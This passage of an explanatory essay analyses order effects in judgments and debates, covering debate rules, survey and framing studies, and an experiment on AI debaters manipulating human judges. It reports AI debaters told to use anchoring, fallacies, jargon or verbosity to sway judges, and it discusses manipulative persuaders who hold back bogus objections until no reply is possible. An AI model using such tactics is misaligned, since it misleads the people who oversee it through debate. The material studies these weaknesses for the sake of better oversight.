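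This is reasonable because each reply gives information about the days not cited. B's supporter could have rebutted Monday by citing Tuesday, so choosing Wednesday instead suggests that A won Tuesday as well. A then has two days and needs only one of the remaining two, which gives it a 75% chance of being the better channel. In the other order, A's supporter could have rebutted Wednesday by citing Thursday, so the failure to do so counts in B's favour. Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* connects this to ordinary conversation, in which people often mean more than they literally say.

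Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under every rule with only three mistakes, the verdict on at least one pair of points depends on which point is raised first. A listener who insisted on the same verdict in both orders would therefore make at least four mistakes.

They don't offer this as a general theory of debate, and they don't expect anyone to use such an odd table. People need rules they can put into words, such as "answer a Far East city with a Far East city". In the example with the capitals, that is the best sequential rule that distinguishes only between the Far East and everywhere else, and it makes seven mistakes. A judge that simply prefers the last speech isn't drawing inferences from the debaters' choices. The argument shows that an order effect can be part of good judgment. The only way to tell whether a particular effect is part of good judgment is to check verdicts against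 the truth, which the moral dilemmas that Carro and colleagues used don't allow.

### A fair contest with the same number of mistakes

Under the weekday rule, the opener wrongly wins in two cases, when its channel won only Monday and Tuesday or only Wednesday and Thursday. It wrongly loses in one case, when its channel won only Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If A's supporter always opens, A wins 17 of the 32 cases and B wins 15, although each should win 16.

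A coin toss to decide who opens removes this advantage.

| Who opens | Cases A wrongly wins | Cases B wrongly wins | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Always B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Coin toss, on average | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The contest is now fair, since each side can expect to win 16 of the 32 cases. But the listener is still wrong in three of them, or about 9%, because the coin toss only determines which side benefits from the mistakes and doesn't prevent them.

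Holding the debate in both orders would help more. In 26 of the 32 cases, both orders lead to the right verdict. In the other six, only one order does, so every mistake would show up as a disagreement between the two verdicts. The listener would still have to work out which verdict to trust, and would need time for two debates. If there is time to hear about more days, a single longer debate might be better.

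A different rule can remove the mistakes. Glazer and Rubinstein describe a debate in which the opener claims, without proof, that its channel won three specific days, and the other side wins if it can show that one of these claims is false. An opener whose channel won three days can name them safely, and any other opener has to make at least one false claim. The two sides have different jobs, but the verdict is always right, so it doesn't matter who opens.

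Balancing the order can reduce accuracy when the debaters differ in ability. In experiments by Xu, Hooi and Qiao, teams were right 68.8% of the time with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last, so a random choice between the two orders would average 67.6%. Someone who knows which model is stronger would get more correct answers by always letting it speak first.

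## A debate experiment with balanced speaking order and one manipulated side

A debater can win votes through style as well as speaking order, and balancing the order does not control for style. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured both effects in one experiment. Each of 369 judges read one AI debate about a detective story and decided which of two suspects was guilty. The stories had known culprits, so the researchers could tell which judges were right.

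### Moving a style from one side to the other

In every debate, one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story had suspected most. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears during a party. One side accused Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels could have left marks in the bedroom carpet, and the other accused Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit had pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Judges saw only the debate and could earn a $0.50 bonus for choosing the culprit.

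For 297 of the judges, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias in human judgment, while the other side argued plainly. There were four styles:

- Anchoring, in which the debater keeps returning to a starting point set early in the debate.
- Fallacy, in which the debater relies repeatedly on one faulty shortcut in reasoning.
- Jargon, in which legal or forensic terms make the argument sound more expert.
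- Verbosity, in which the debater uses more words and detail than the argument needs.

The other 72 judges read debates in which both sides argued plainly.

The manipulated side accused the culprit in half of the manipulated debates and the rival in the other half. The project's web page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes the idea as moving the same advantage from one side to the other and seeing whether the winner changes. Moving the style from the second speaker to the first raised the first speaker's vote share by 17.2 percentage points. The average shift toward the manipulated side is half of this, 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

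No single style had a significant effect. The estimates ranged from 7.1 points for fallacy to 11.1 for verbosity, whose interval ran from −0.8 to 22.3. But only 72 to 76 people judged each style, and a test that small would detect a true shift of 8.6 points only about a third of the time. The results therefore support an effect of the four styles together, but they don't show which styles work or whether one is stronger than another.

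Verbosity is also the least clear case of manipulation, because the verbose side added supporting detail as well as words, and a judge could reasonably give some weight to that detail.

### Style and speaking order in the same verdicts

The manipulated side won 66.9% of the votes when it spoke first and 50.3% when it spoke second. The arithmetic that separates a candidate from its slot works here too. Let *q* be the pull of the style and *b* the advantage of speaking first, both in percentage points above an even split. Counting votes for the manipulated side gives

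Manipulated side first: *q* + *b* = 66.9 − 50 = 16.9

Manipulated side second: *q* − *b* = 50.3 − 50 = 0.3

Half the sum is *q* = 8.6, and half the difference is *b* = 8.3. With the percentages rounded to 67 and 50, the mean is 58.5% and both effects are 8.5. Averaging over the two positions removes the advantage of speaking first and leaves the effect of the style, so the main result is already averaged over speaking order.

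Speaking first helped about as much as using one of the styles, so when the manipulated side spoke second, the two effects cancelled almost exactly. The balanced design avoids two errors. Always putting that side second would have suggested that style made no difference, and always putting it first would have doubled the estimated effect.

The calculation assumes that a style has the same effect for either speaker. If so, the first speaker's share in the plain debates should be about 58%, midway between its share when it used the style (66.9%) and its share when its opponent did (49.7%). But 70.8% of judges chose the first speaker there. Compared with the plain debates, using a style lowered the first speaker's share by 3.9 points and raised the second speaker's by 21.1.

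The average of −3.9 and 21.1 is again 8.6, so an average shift of 8.6 points could come from a style that helps both speakers equally or from one that helps only the second. The difference between the two speakers is only slightly larger than chance would easily explain. There were also only four plain debates, one for each story, so something peculiar to those texts could have produced the difference.

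### Accuracy with and without the styles

The manipulation barely changed the judges' average accuracy, which was 51.4% in the plain debates and 51.5% in the manipulated ones. In the manipulated debates, accuracy was about 60% when the manipulated side accused the culprit and about 43% when it accused the rival. The styles helped the true and false accusations by about the same amount, so the gains and losses cancelled out in the average.

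This matters for using debate to supervise AI, which depends on the truth having an advantage. Extra persuasiveness helped the correct side in Khan and colleagues' experiments, but there another model chose the best of many drafts, and that draft may have contained a better argument. Liu and colleagues tried to change how an argument was presented without changing its substance, and there is no obvious reason why that would favour the truth.

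Judges performed close to chance even after reading the plain debates. Liu and colleagues had no group that judged the suspects without reading a debate, so the experiment can't show whether reading one helped.

### Four stories, each in one order

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, 75% versus 32%. Liu and colleagues say their balanced design lets them estimate such effects without confounding.

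The styles were balanced within each story. Each side used them in half of the manipulated debates, so neither the speaking order nor the plausibility of a suspect could favour the manipulated side. But the speaking order never changed within a story. The side accusing the culprit always opened in two of the stories, and the side accusing the rival always opened in the other two. The gap between 63% and 41% therefore comes from comparing different stories.

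Suppose the case itself, apart from speaking order, makes judges lean toward the culprit by *e* points. Let *e*₁ be the average lean in the two stories where the culprit's accuser speaks first, and *e*₂ the average in the other two.

Culprit's accuser first: accuracy = 50 + *e*₁ + *b*

Culprit's accuser second: accuracy = 50 + *e*₂ − *b*

Half the difference is *b* + (*e*₁ − *e*₂)/2, which is 11 points. If the cases against the culprits were equally convincing in both pairs of stories, all 11 points would come from speaking first. But the accuracy figures would be the same if order made no difference and the case against the culprit were 13 points more convincing than the case against the rival in the first pair and 9 points less convincing in the second. The estimate of *b* = 8.3 from the manipulated debates has the same problem.

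Visitors to the website that published the stories had voted on whether each suspect was guilty, which gives some evidence of how convincing the suspects were. The table compares those votes with the accuracy of the 242 debate judges whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Who the first speaker accused | Readers who thought the culprit guilty | Readers who thought the rival guilty | Debate judges who were right |
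|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | Culprit | 82% | 34% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | Culprit | 58% | 55% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | Rival | 66% | 48% | 29% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | Rival | 88% | 25% | 51% |

Accuracy differed by 22 points between the last two stories, even though they had the same speaking order. That difference is as large as the gap Liu and colleagues attribute to order, so differences between stories could be enough to produce that gap. Accuracy was highest in the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, but this would happen by chance one time in six if order made no difference.

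In the readers' votes, however, the culprit stood out from the rival more clearly, on average, in the two stories where the rival's accuser spoke first. If that difference had carried over to the debates, the comparison would understate the advantage of speaking first. But the debates seem to have changed how guilty the suspects looked. Nearly nine in ten readers who voted on the trophy thief thought him guilty, while only about half of the debate judges chose him.

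Six language models also judged all the debates. They leaned toward the second speaker, choosing that side in 60% of their verdicts on the manipulated debates. Since the first speaker's case wasn't plainly stronger to every reader, it is a little more likely that people were responding to the order, although the models may have their own position bias. An advantage for the first speaker seems plausible, but four stories are too few to establish it or measure its size.

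The reported significance of the order effect (p < 0.001) doesn't reflect this uncertainty, because the test allows for variation between judges but not between stories. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) shows that ignoring either kind of variation can seriously bias an analysis. In an article on implicit measures, Katie Wolsiefer explains that when an analysis ignores variation between stimuli, its results can be generalized to new participants only if they see exactly the same materials. The 8.6-point shift isn't confounded with the stories, but other stories might give a larger or smaller shift.

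### What both orders of each story would add

If each story ran in both orders, the culprit's accuser would speak first for some judges and second for others. The lean toward the culprit would be the same in both groups, so half the difference in their accuracy would give the advantage of speaking first in that story. With four such estimates, the researchers could see whether the advantage was similar across stories or came from one unusual story.

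They could also compare the same accusation in the same style when it comes first and when it comes second. This would test whether the styles help the second speaker more, as the plain debates suggest they might.

This wouldn't have to take more judges, because the researchers could divide the same 400 recruits among twice as many debates. Each debate would have fewer judges, but each average would still include about as many. The researchers might not need new speeches either. Each reply answers the other side's accusation without depending on its exact wording, so they could probably swap the order of the finished speeches, as in a simultaneous debate.

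The first speaker was always called Side A, as in Khan and colleagues' debates, so to separate the effects of label and order, the order would have to change while each suspect's accuser kept its letter. The second speaker also had the last word, so *b* measures the value of speaking first minus the value of speaking last. In Carro and colleagues' sequential debates, where the judge was a language model, the second speaker usually won.

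### Judges who noticed the style

After giving their verdicts, judges rated how noticeable any biased debating was. Of those who had read a manipulated debate, 55% reported noticing some, but so did 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the manipulated side, and 11% also identified its style.

Judges who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%, p = 0.014). Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing bias may prompt people to discount an argument, but the numbers behind those percentages can also be interpreted differently.

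| | Named the manipulated side as biased | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the manipulated side | 42 | 132 |
| Chose the other side | 46 | 77 |

Of the people who rejected the manipulated side, 37% later called it the more biased side, compared with 24% of those who chose it. The verdict came first, so it may have influenced the answer about bias. *When disagreement gets ugly* reports that people see those who disagree with them as biased, and a judge who had just decided that Barrow was innocent might well see the side accusing him as biased.

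Random assignment made the judges who read different versions of the debate comparable, but it didn't do the same for the judges who named the manipulated side and those who didn't, so it can't settle which explanation is right. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that splitting participants by something measured after the treatment can bias a comparison by any amount and in either direction. It found this or a similar practice in almost half of 75 experimental studies in leading political science journals. A better test would warn a random half of the judges about the style before they read the debate.

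Judges who noticed the style may have discounted it, but they were no better at finding the culprit. Those who named the manipulated side were right 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the other judges. The manipulated side was telling the truth in half of the debates, so discounting it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, and those who said they were familiar with the style in their debate followed it as often as anyone else.

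The judges' explanations offer a weak but more hopeful sign. People who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. In the necklace story, 29 of the 34 who cited such evidence chose Fiona Duncan, compared with 4 of the other 16. But in the story of the missing quarterback, people who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than the others, and hardly anyone cited it in the two stories with the lowest accuracy. Judges who relied on physical evidence also chose the manipulated side 69% of the time, so relying on it didn't make them resistant to style.

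### Debates selected for their effect

Before recruiting people, Liu and colleagues tested the manipulated debates on the six language models and kept those in which the style had changed at least one model's verdict. In the 64 debates that remained, every change was toward the manipulated side. The models chose that side in 75% of their verdicts, compared with 59% for people, but the models' figure is inflated because the researchers used the same verdicts to select the debates.

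The selection probably raised the human figure too. If models and people respond to some of the same features, debates that moved a model are more likely to move a person. The 8.6 points were therefore measured on styles that had already worked on some judge, and a debater who simply adopted one of these styles might gain less.

However, a debater trying to win could make the same selection, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did with their drafts. The selected debates may be the more realistic test against such an opponent. Liu and colleagues told their debaters which styles to use, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained to win debates would learn to use them unprompted.

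## What an average over orders measures

An average over two orders estimates different things in different experiments. If each detective story ran in both orders, the researchers would have two accuracy figures per story and would probably average them. Each person could still read only one order, so the average would combine different people's answers. When a language model compares two finished answers, the same model judges both orders. When two models rerun a debate with the other side opening, they produce new arguments, so the average combines two different debates.

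| What changes | Examples | What the average estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Only the order | A language model comparing two answers or judging a simultaneous debate | How often this judge would choose an option, given these texts, if a coin toss decided the order |
| The order and the people | Mock trials, trolley cases | The share of such people who would choose an option if a coin toss decided which order each of them saw |
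| The order and the arguments | Sequential debates | How often a side would win if a coin toss decided who opened |

Counterbalanced experiments in which everyone goes through both conditions also average over people, though unequal carryover can bias the result.

Each of these averages predicts what would happen if the order were random. Evaluators usually want to know something else, which is what the judges really favour. To see when the average answers that question, sort the judges in a two-option choice by what they would do in each order:

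- a share *a* would choose option 1 in both orders
- a share *b* would choose option 2 in both orders
- a share *f* would choose option 1 only in the first order
- a share *d* would choose option 1 only in the second order

Option 1 gets *a* + *f* in the first order and *a* + *d* in the second. The average is *a* + (*f* + *d*)/2, so it counts each judge who reverses as half a vote for each option. If the consistent judges choose what they prefer, the average matches the whole group's preferences only when exactly half of the judges who reverse prefer option 1.

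A language model can judge every pair in both orders, which reveals all four shares (as shares of pairs instead of judges). When each person sees only one order, researchers have two figures and know that the shares add up to 100%, which isn't enough to work out four unknowns. Showing people both orders may not help much, because what they see first can affect their second choice.

### Goldin and Reck's framework

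Economists have the same problem when people's choices depend on how a company presents the options. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, give the example of an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose that 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% when they have to opt out. Goldin and Reck call the presentation a frame, and the order of the options is another of their examples. They make four assumptions:

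- **Separability:** The frame doesn't affect what people prefer. Someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer isn't showing a framing effect, because the season changes which one they would rather have.
- **Exogeneity:** The frame a person gets is unrelated to how that person would choose. Random assignment guarantees this.
- **Consistency:** Anyone who would choose the same option in both frames prefers that option.
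- **Monotonicity:** The frame moves people in only one direction. Some customers may give permission only when it is the default, but nobody gives permission only when it isn't.

Monotonicity means that *d* is zero, which leaves three unknowns. The 40% who opt in would then give permission either way, and the 35% who opt out would refuse either way. The remaining 25% follow the frame. Among the 75% who are consistent, 53% (40/75) prefer to give permission. The average over the two frames is 52.5%.

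These figures are close, and they will always be on the same side of 50%. Since *a* + *b* + *f* = 1, the average can be rewritten:

average = *a* + *f*/2 = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

The average is above 50% exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, meaning that most of the consistent judges favour option 1. It is never further from 50% than the share of consistent judges who favour option 1. Here that share is 3.3 points above 50%, and multiplying 3.3 by the 75% of judges who are consistent puts the average 2.5 points above 50%.

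That shrinkage matters when an option needs more than a simple majority. Goldin and Reck mention a referendum in which the wording of the question affects the vote. Suppose the measure needs two thirds of the vote. Under either wording, 50% of voters would support it and 20% would oppose it, while the other 30% would support it under one wording and oppose it under the other. Of the consistent voters, 71% are in favour. If officials give each wording to half the voters, support comes to 65% and the measure fails.

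The separability assumption is plausible when judges compare two finished answers, but not in a sequential debate, where changing the order produces new arguments. The consistency assumption fails if judges also have a bias that stays the same in both orders, such as a language model's tendency to rate answers with headings and bold text higher.

### What the people who follow the order prefer

Even if all four assumptions hold, the average can be wrong about the whole group. The share of customers who prefer to give permission could be from 40% to 65%, depending on what the 25% who follow the frame would rather do. The average of 52.5% is correct only if they divide evenly.

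Goldin and Reck apply their method to a large American firm that began enrolling new employees in its pension plan automatically in 1998. Before the change, 49.1% of new employees joined. Afterwards, 85.9% stayed in. The average of the two rates is 67.5%, but among the 63.2% of employees who would make the same choice under either default, 77.7% preferred to join.

The employees who followed the default were probably less keen on the plan than the consistent employees. Better-paid employees were more consistent and more likely to want to join. When Goldin and Reck assumed that employees who followed the default had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that 75% of all employees wanted to join. When they assumed that people follow the default if they have little at stake, the estimate was 69%. Both estimates are above the plain average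 because each implies that more than half of the employees who followed the default wanted to join.

We can also learn about these people by weakening the frame and seeing what they choose. Goldin and Reck give an example with invented figures for the internet company. Suppose it makes its privacy controls easier to use, and permission rates become 45% under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Now 45% of customers always give permission, 50% never do, and only 5% follow the frame. The change made 20% of all customers consistent, with 5% choosing permission and 15% choosing refusal. At most half of all customers therefore prefer to give permission, although the average under the old controls was 52.5%.

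An evaluator could try something similar with a language-model judge by letting it reason for longer on the pairs where its verdict reversed. The method works only if the change makes judges less sensitive to the order without altering what they favour. Telling philosophers to reflect on the trolley cases met neither condition, because it changed their ratings and left the order effect about as large as before.

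### Reversals that cancel out

Monotonicity often fails for language-model judges. In *BayesJudge*, for example, DeepSeek V4 Flash's reversals favoured the second slot 68 times and the first slot 38 times. If the evaluators had seen each comparison in only one order, the difference between the orders would have reflected a net 30 reversals instead of all 106.

In an extreme case, all the reversals cancel:

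| Share of judges | Choice in the first order | Choice in the second order | Real preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 1 |
| 30% | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| 30% | Option 2 | Option 1 | Option 2 |

Option 1 gets 70% of the votes in each order, so the average is also 70% and no order effect is visible. Yet 60% of the judges would reverse their choice if the order were swapped, and 60% prefer option 2. Monotonicity would rule this out, because the share who prefer option 1 would have to lie between the results for the two orders. Goldin and Reck point out that without monotonicity, most people can prefer the option that loses in every frame.

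The example only works if everyone who reverses prefers the same option, which is unlikely to be exactly true. But something like it could happen if people who prefer option 1 feel strongly and people who prefer option 2 don't. The first group might pick option 1 wherever it appears, while the second might choose by position, with some favouring whatever comes first and others whatever comes last.

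Goldin and Reck's bounds show how far the average can mislead in this way. Suppose the average for option 1 is *m*. The lowest possible share of consistent supporters occurs when everyone else reverses, so that each of them adds half a vote:

*m* = *a* + (1 − *a*)/2, so *a* = 2*m* − 1

With an average of 70%, as few as 40% of judges may prefer option 1, so the population in the table is the worst possible case. The average must exceed 75% to guarantee that most people prefer the option. In the pension data, the average of 67.5% guarantees only that at least 35% do.

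The consistent judges all favour option 1, so they agree with the average about which option the majority prefers, and both are wrong about the group as a whole. Judging everything in both orders would reveal that 60% of verdicts reverse, but none of the usual rules for split verdicts would put option 2 ahead. Counting a split as half a win gives option 1 70%, leaving splits out gives it 100%, and requiring a win in both orders gives it 40% to option 2's 0%. The evaluator needs other evidence about the people who reverse, such as what they choose when they have more time or more at stake.

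### Trusting only choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, call the order of the options an ancillary condition, meaning a feature of the situation that may affect a person's choice but that a planner choosing for that person would treat as irrelevant. Under their more cautious rule, option X is better for the person than option Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available. If the choice between two options changes with the order, the rule doesn't rank them.

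Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves two options unranked when the choice between them reverses with their order, whereas averaging always produces a result. Leaving the options unranked is different from calling a tie, which would mean that they are about equally good. Someone whose choice reverses may have a strong preference that the order obscures.

The two approaches resemble voting systems in which each order has a vote. Averaging adds up the votes, while Bernheim and Rangel require unanimity. They prove that this comparison is exact if the person's choices within each condition follow a stable ranking, as if a different "self" were choosing in each condition.

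| | Better off with option 1 | Better off with option 2 | Not ranked | Average for option 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who follow the frame in one direction | 40% | 35% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Judges whose reversals cancel out | 40% | 0% | 60% | 70% |

An evaluator who applies the rule to the second group would correctly avoid concluding that 70% favour option 1. The rule doesn't show that most of them prefer option 2, but finding no ranking for 60% would give the evaluator a reason not to rely on the average.

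The main argument for the rule is that it never ranks another available option above one the person chose in any of the orders that count. Averaging does, because it ranks an option that wins in two orders out of three above the one the person chose in the third. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other rule with this property can rank more pairs of options than theirs.

Their rule also can't rank options in a circle, provided that the evaluator knows what the person would choose from every set of options. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and C over A, regardless of order. These pairs alone don't determine a best option. If the judge also picks A when all three are available, the rule leaves A and C unranked, because each was chosen when the other was available. This breaks the circle and makes A the best of the three. Language-model judges that compare only pairs don't provide choices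 from larger sets, so the circles that Feng and colleagues found would remain even if every verdict were the same in both orders.

Goldin and Reck object that researchers usually see each person choose only once, so they can't tell whose choices would reverse. They also object that even when researchers can tell, the rule gives no guidance about the people whose choices reverse, and those are the people affected by the decision about which frame to use.

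Unanimity also becomes harder to achieve as evaluators test more orders. If a judge picks X in 95% of orders, it will pick X in both of two independently chosen orders about 90% of the time, but in all of 24 such orders only 29% of the time. Testing more orders makes an average more precise, but it eventually makes the unanimity rule leave options unranked even when the judge almost always ranks them the same way. Evaluators could relax the rule to require, say, 90% agreement, but it would then sometimes overrule a choice the judge made in a minority of orders.

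### When there may be no earlier answer

In the examples so far, people whose answers reverse with the order have had a preference that the order hides. Some psychologists doubt that such a preference always exists. They often cite a Gallup poll from September 1997, one of several that Moore (2002) reviewed in *Measuring New Types of Question-Order Effects*. Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were each honest and trustworthy. Half of the sample heard Clinton's name first, and half heard Gore's first.

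| | Asked first | Asked second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% | 53.5% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Gore's lead | 18 points | 3 points | 10.5 points |

The order reduced Gore's lead from 18 points to 3. The average lead is 10.5 points, but it isn't clear that this corresponds to an opinion any American held.

Wang and Busemeyer (2015), in *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology*, argue that people construct an answer to a survey question when they need one, rather than simply reporting an existing attitude, and that this answer becomes part of the context for the next question. On this view, someone may have no definite opinion about Gore's honesty until a pollster asks, and asking about Clinton first changes the opinion they form.

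They express this idea using the mathematics of quantum theory, as one of the models of mock jurors' verdicts does. In the simplest version of their model, an arrow represents a person's state of mind and each possible answer has its own direction. The closer the arrow is to an answer's direction, the more likely the person is to give that answer. After the person answers, the arrow points exactly in the direction of that answer, and the person considers the next question from that new state.

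*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) gives an example in which the arrow starts close to "yes" for Gore and somewhat further from "yes" for Clinton. The chance of a "yes" is 96% for Gore when he comes first and 70% for Clinton when he does. The directions for the two "yes" answers are 45 degrees apart, so any answer to one question leaves the arrow halfway between "yes" and "no" on the other. Gore therefore loses his lead when the politicians come second, because each then has a 50% chance of a "yes".

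The model also makes a prediction that doesn't depend on where the arrow starts. If the two "yes" directions are an angle *θ* apart, so are the two "no" directions. Whatever a person answers first, the chance that the second answer matches is cos² *θ*. That chance is the same in either order, so the share of people who give different answers about the two politicians should be too. Wang and Busemeyer prove that this "QQ equality" also holds for versions of the model with more dimensions.

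It held almost exactly in the Gallup poll. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 22.1% gave different answers to the two when Clinton came first, and 22.5% did when Gore came first. The order mainly changed how many people trusted both politicians and how many trusted neither.

Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, tested the equality on 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and on two laboratory experiments. The results strongly supported it, which is impressive because the prediction has no parameters that can be adjusted to fit the data.

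The equality should hold only if nothing but the first answer affects the second. It failed in a 1999 poll about whether two disgraced baseball players, Pete Rose and Shoeless Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the Hall of Fame. When Rose came first, 34% of people gave different answers for the two players, compared with 19% when Jackson did. The pollsters had described each player's offence just before asking about him, so people received new information between the two questions.

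### A rival explanation

The equality doesn't prove that people lacked opinions beforehand. In a reply to the 2014 paper, *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments* offers models based on ordinary probability in which people tend to repeat a choice. A simple model of this kind shows how people who already had opinions could still produce the equality.

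Suppose everyone polled has a fixed opinion of both politicians, and 47% trust both, 28% trust only Gore, 5% trust only Clinton and 20% trust neither. Everyone answers the first question truthfully, but a third then repeat that answer to the second question, perhaps to seem consistent. Those who trust only Gore and repeat themselves say "yes" twice if Gore comes first and "no" twice if Clinton does.

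| Answers | Clinton first, poll | Clinton first, model | Gore first, poll | Gore first, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 49.0% | 48.7% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Only Gore honest | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| Only Clinton honest | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Neither honest | 28.9% | 29.3% | 21.3% | 21.7% |

The shares in this model are invented to fit the poll, so the close match is only weak evidence that the model is true. But the QQ equality follows from the model whatever the shares are, because in both orders a third of the people with different opinions of the two men hide the difference by repeating their first answer, and two thirds reveal it.

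The average means different things under the two explanations. If people have fixed opinions and sometimes repeat themselves, the first responses give the right answer. Gore's real lead in the model is 23 points, and his lead in first responses among people who answered both questions was also 23. Averaging over the orders gives 15, because it mixes truthful first answers with second answers that sometimes repeat the first. If people construct their opinions when asked, neither figure is more real than the other, and the average describes only what a poll with a random order would find.

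Wang and Busemeyer cite two field experiments in which order effects on political opinions shrank as the 1988 and 1992 presidential elections approached. They suggest that people who have had to think about several issues together form settled answers to them. But philosophers who already knew the trolley problem were as sensitive to order as those who didn't, so familiarity doesn't always reduce order effects.

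The quantum models also have problems. In the simplest version, the chance of trusting Gore after saying that Clinton is honest must equal the chance of trusting Clinton after saying that Gore is. In the Gallup poll these were 92% and 74%. Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2015) derive more equations of this kind to test the simpler models. More complex versions can avoid this problem, but Khrennikov, Basieva and colleagues (2014), in *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements*, point out another. People usually repeat their answer when asked the same question again, even after a different question in between. In the arrow example, answering about Gore would erase the answer about Clinton, and half of the people would change it when asked again. Standard quantum models can explain either stable answers or order effects, but not both.

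*Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* concludes that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". That may be right for opinions people form on the spot, but not when a language model has to decide which of two answers to a maths problem is correct, because the correct answer doesn't depend on which is shown first. The two answers on Japanese business etiquette are a less clear case, because GPT-4 may have had no preference between them until the prompt put one of them first.

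Gold and List's model suggests another possibility, that a person's dispositions are fixed but implicitly inconsistent. Such a person has definite dispositions before hearing the question, but no single answer follows from them. Averaging over two orders would show how often the person reaches each conclusion, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict between the dispositions.

### Why the orders get equal weight

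Averaging usually gives each order the same weight, and the choice of weights can change the result. In the example of the internet company, let *w* be the weight on the opt-out frame. The weighted average is 40% + 25% × *w*, which exceeds 50% only if *w* is more than 0.4. Equal weights therefore produce a majority for giving permission, while a weight of 0.3 produces a majority against it. The 53% among consistent customers does not depend on the weights.

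Equal weights are also the only ones that always produce the winner chosen by most of the consistent judges. Any other weights give one option more than half of each reversal, which can outweigh a narrow lead among those judges. This is a good reason to use equal weights when comparing two language models. Swapping the models' names would only swap their results, so the scoring gives neither an advantage.

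Someone who wants to predict verdicts in real use has less reason to weight the orders equally. If a court always hears the prosecution first, its verdicts will resemble those from experiments that use that order, and a balanced average would predict them less well. The same applies to a website that always lists its own product first.

Weighting the orders unequally can also be more accurate, as it was for the people in Sarnoff's experiment who overreacted to a conflicting last card. But Sarnoff knew the correct probabilities. Without such a standard, an evaluator who gives more weight to one order may just be choosing the result that looks right.

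Bernheim and Rangel face the same decision when they choose which situations their rule should cover. They discuss people who prefer one option when choosing in advance and another when the moment arrives. Some economists trust the earlier choice because temptation hasn't affected it, and others trust the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is near. Bernheim and Rangel say that the choices alone aren't enough to decide who is right. They would rather keep both choices and leave the options unranked, unless there is an independent reason for excluding one of the choices.

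With more than two items, the evaluator also has to choose which orders to include. Rotating three answers gives ABC, BCA and CAB, so each answer comes first once. But A comes before B in two of these orders and after it in only one. If the judge favours whichever of two answers comes earlier, A will still have an advantage over B in an equally weighted average of the three rotations. Using all six orders removes this advantage, because A comes before B in three of them.

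## Whether averaging over orders can identify a manipulative persuader

Averaging verdicts over different speaking orders largely removes any advantage a persuader gets from its position. An evaluator worried about manipulation could also compare the verdicts and suspect the persuader if they differ. This is a poor test, because honest persuaders often cause reversals and manipulative ones often don't.

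### Removing the gain from position

A persuader can benefit from position by getting a better slot than its opponent or by choosing the order in which the judge sees the evidence. In the worked example of Hogarth and Einhorn's model, a persuader who controls the order would put the supporting evidence last, leaving the judge with a belief of 0.74. Averaging over both orders gives 0.65, so the persuader loses the extra 0.09.

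The evaluator doesn't need to know whether anyone was trying to exploit the order, but the persuader must not be able to predict an imbalance in the orders. Rotating a list of three items, for example, leaves an imbalance that a persuader who writes the list can exploit.

Averaging over orders also requires that the arguments make sense wherever they appear. A proof is hard to follow when its steps are shuffled, so averaging over every order would penalise an honest persuader who gives one. The evaluator can keep the steps in sequence as a single block, but then the persuader controls the order within the block.

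### Why reversals are a poor sign of manipulation

Honest and manipulative persuaders can both produce verdicts that change with the order, and both can produce verdicts that don't.

| | Verdict changes with the order | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Honest persuader | Two answers are almost equally good, and the judge's preference for slot A decides between them | The persuader quotes a passage that settles the question |
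| Manipulative persuader | The persuader saves a bogus objection for the last speech, when nobody can reply | The persuader shows only the evidence that supports its claim |

Close questions are probably the most common innocent reason for a verdict to change with the order. Feng and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts far more often on hard pairs than on easy ones, although no one was trying to manipulate the judges.

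Arguments that depend on each other are another innocent cause of order effects. Suppose a persuader points out that a drug trial used ten times the normal dose, and that this trial is the only evidence that the drug is harmful. A judge who hears about the dose first may dismiss it as a technicality and not reconsider it. Both statements are true and relevant, but they are more persuasive in the other order.

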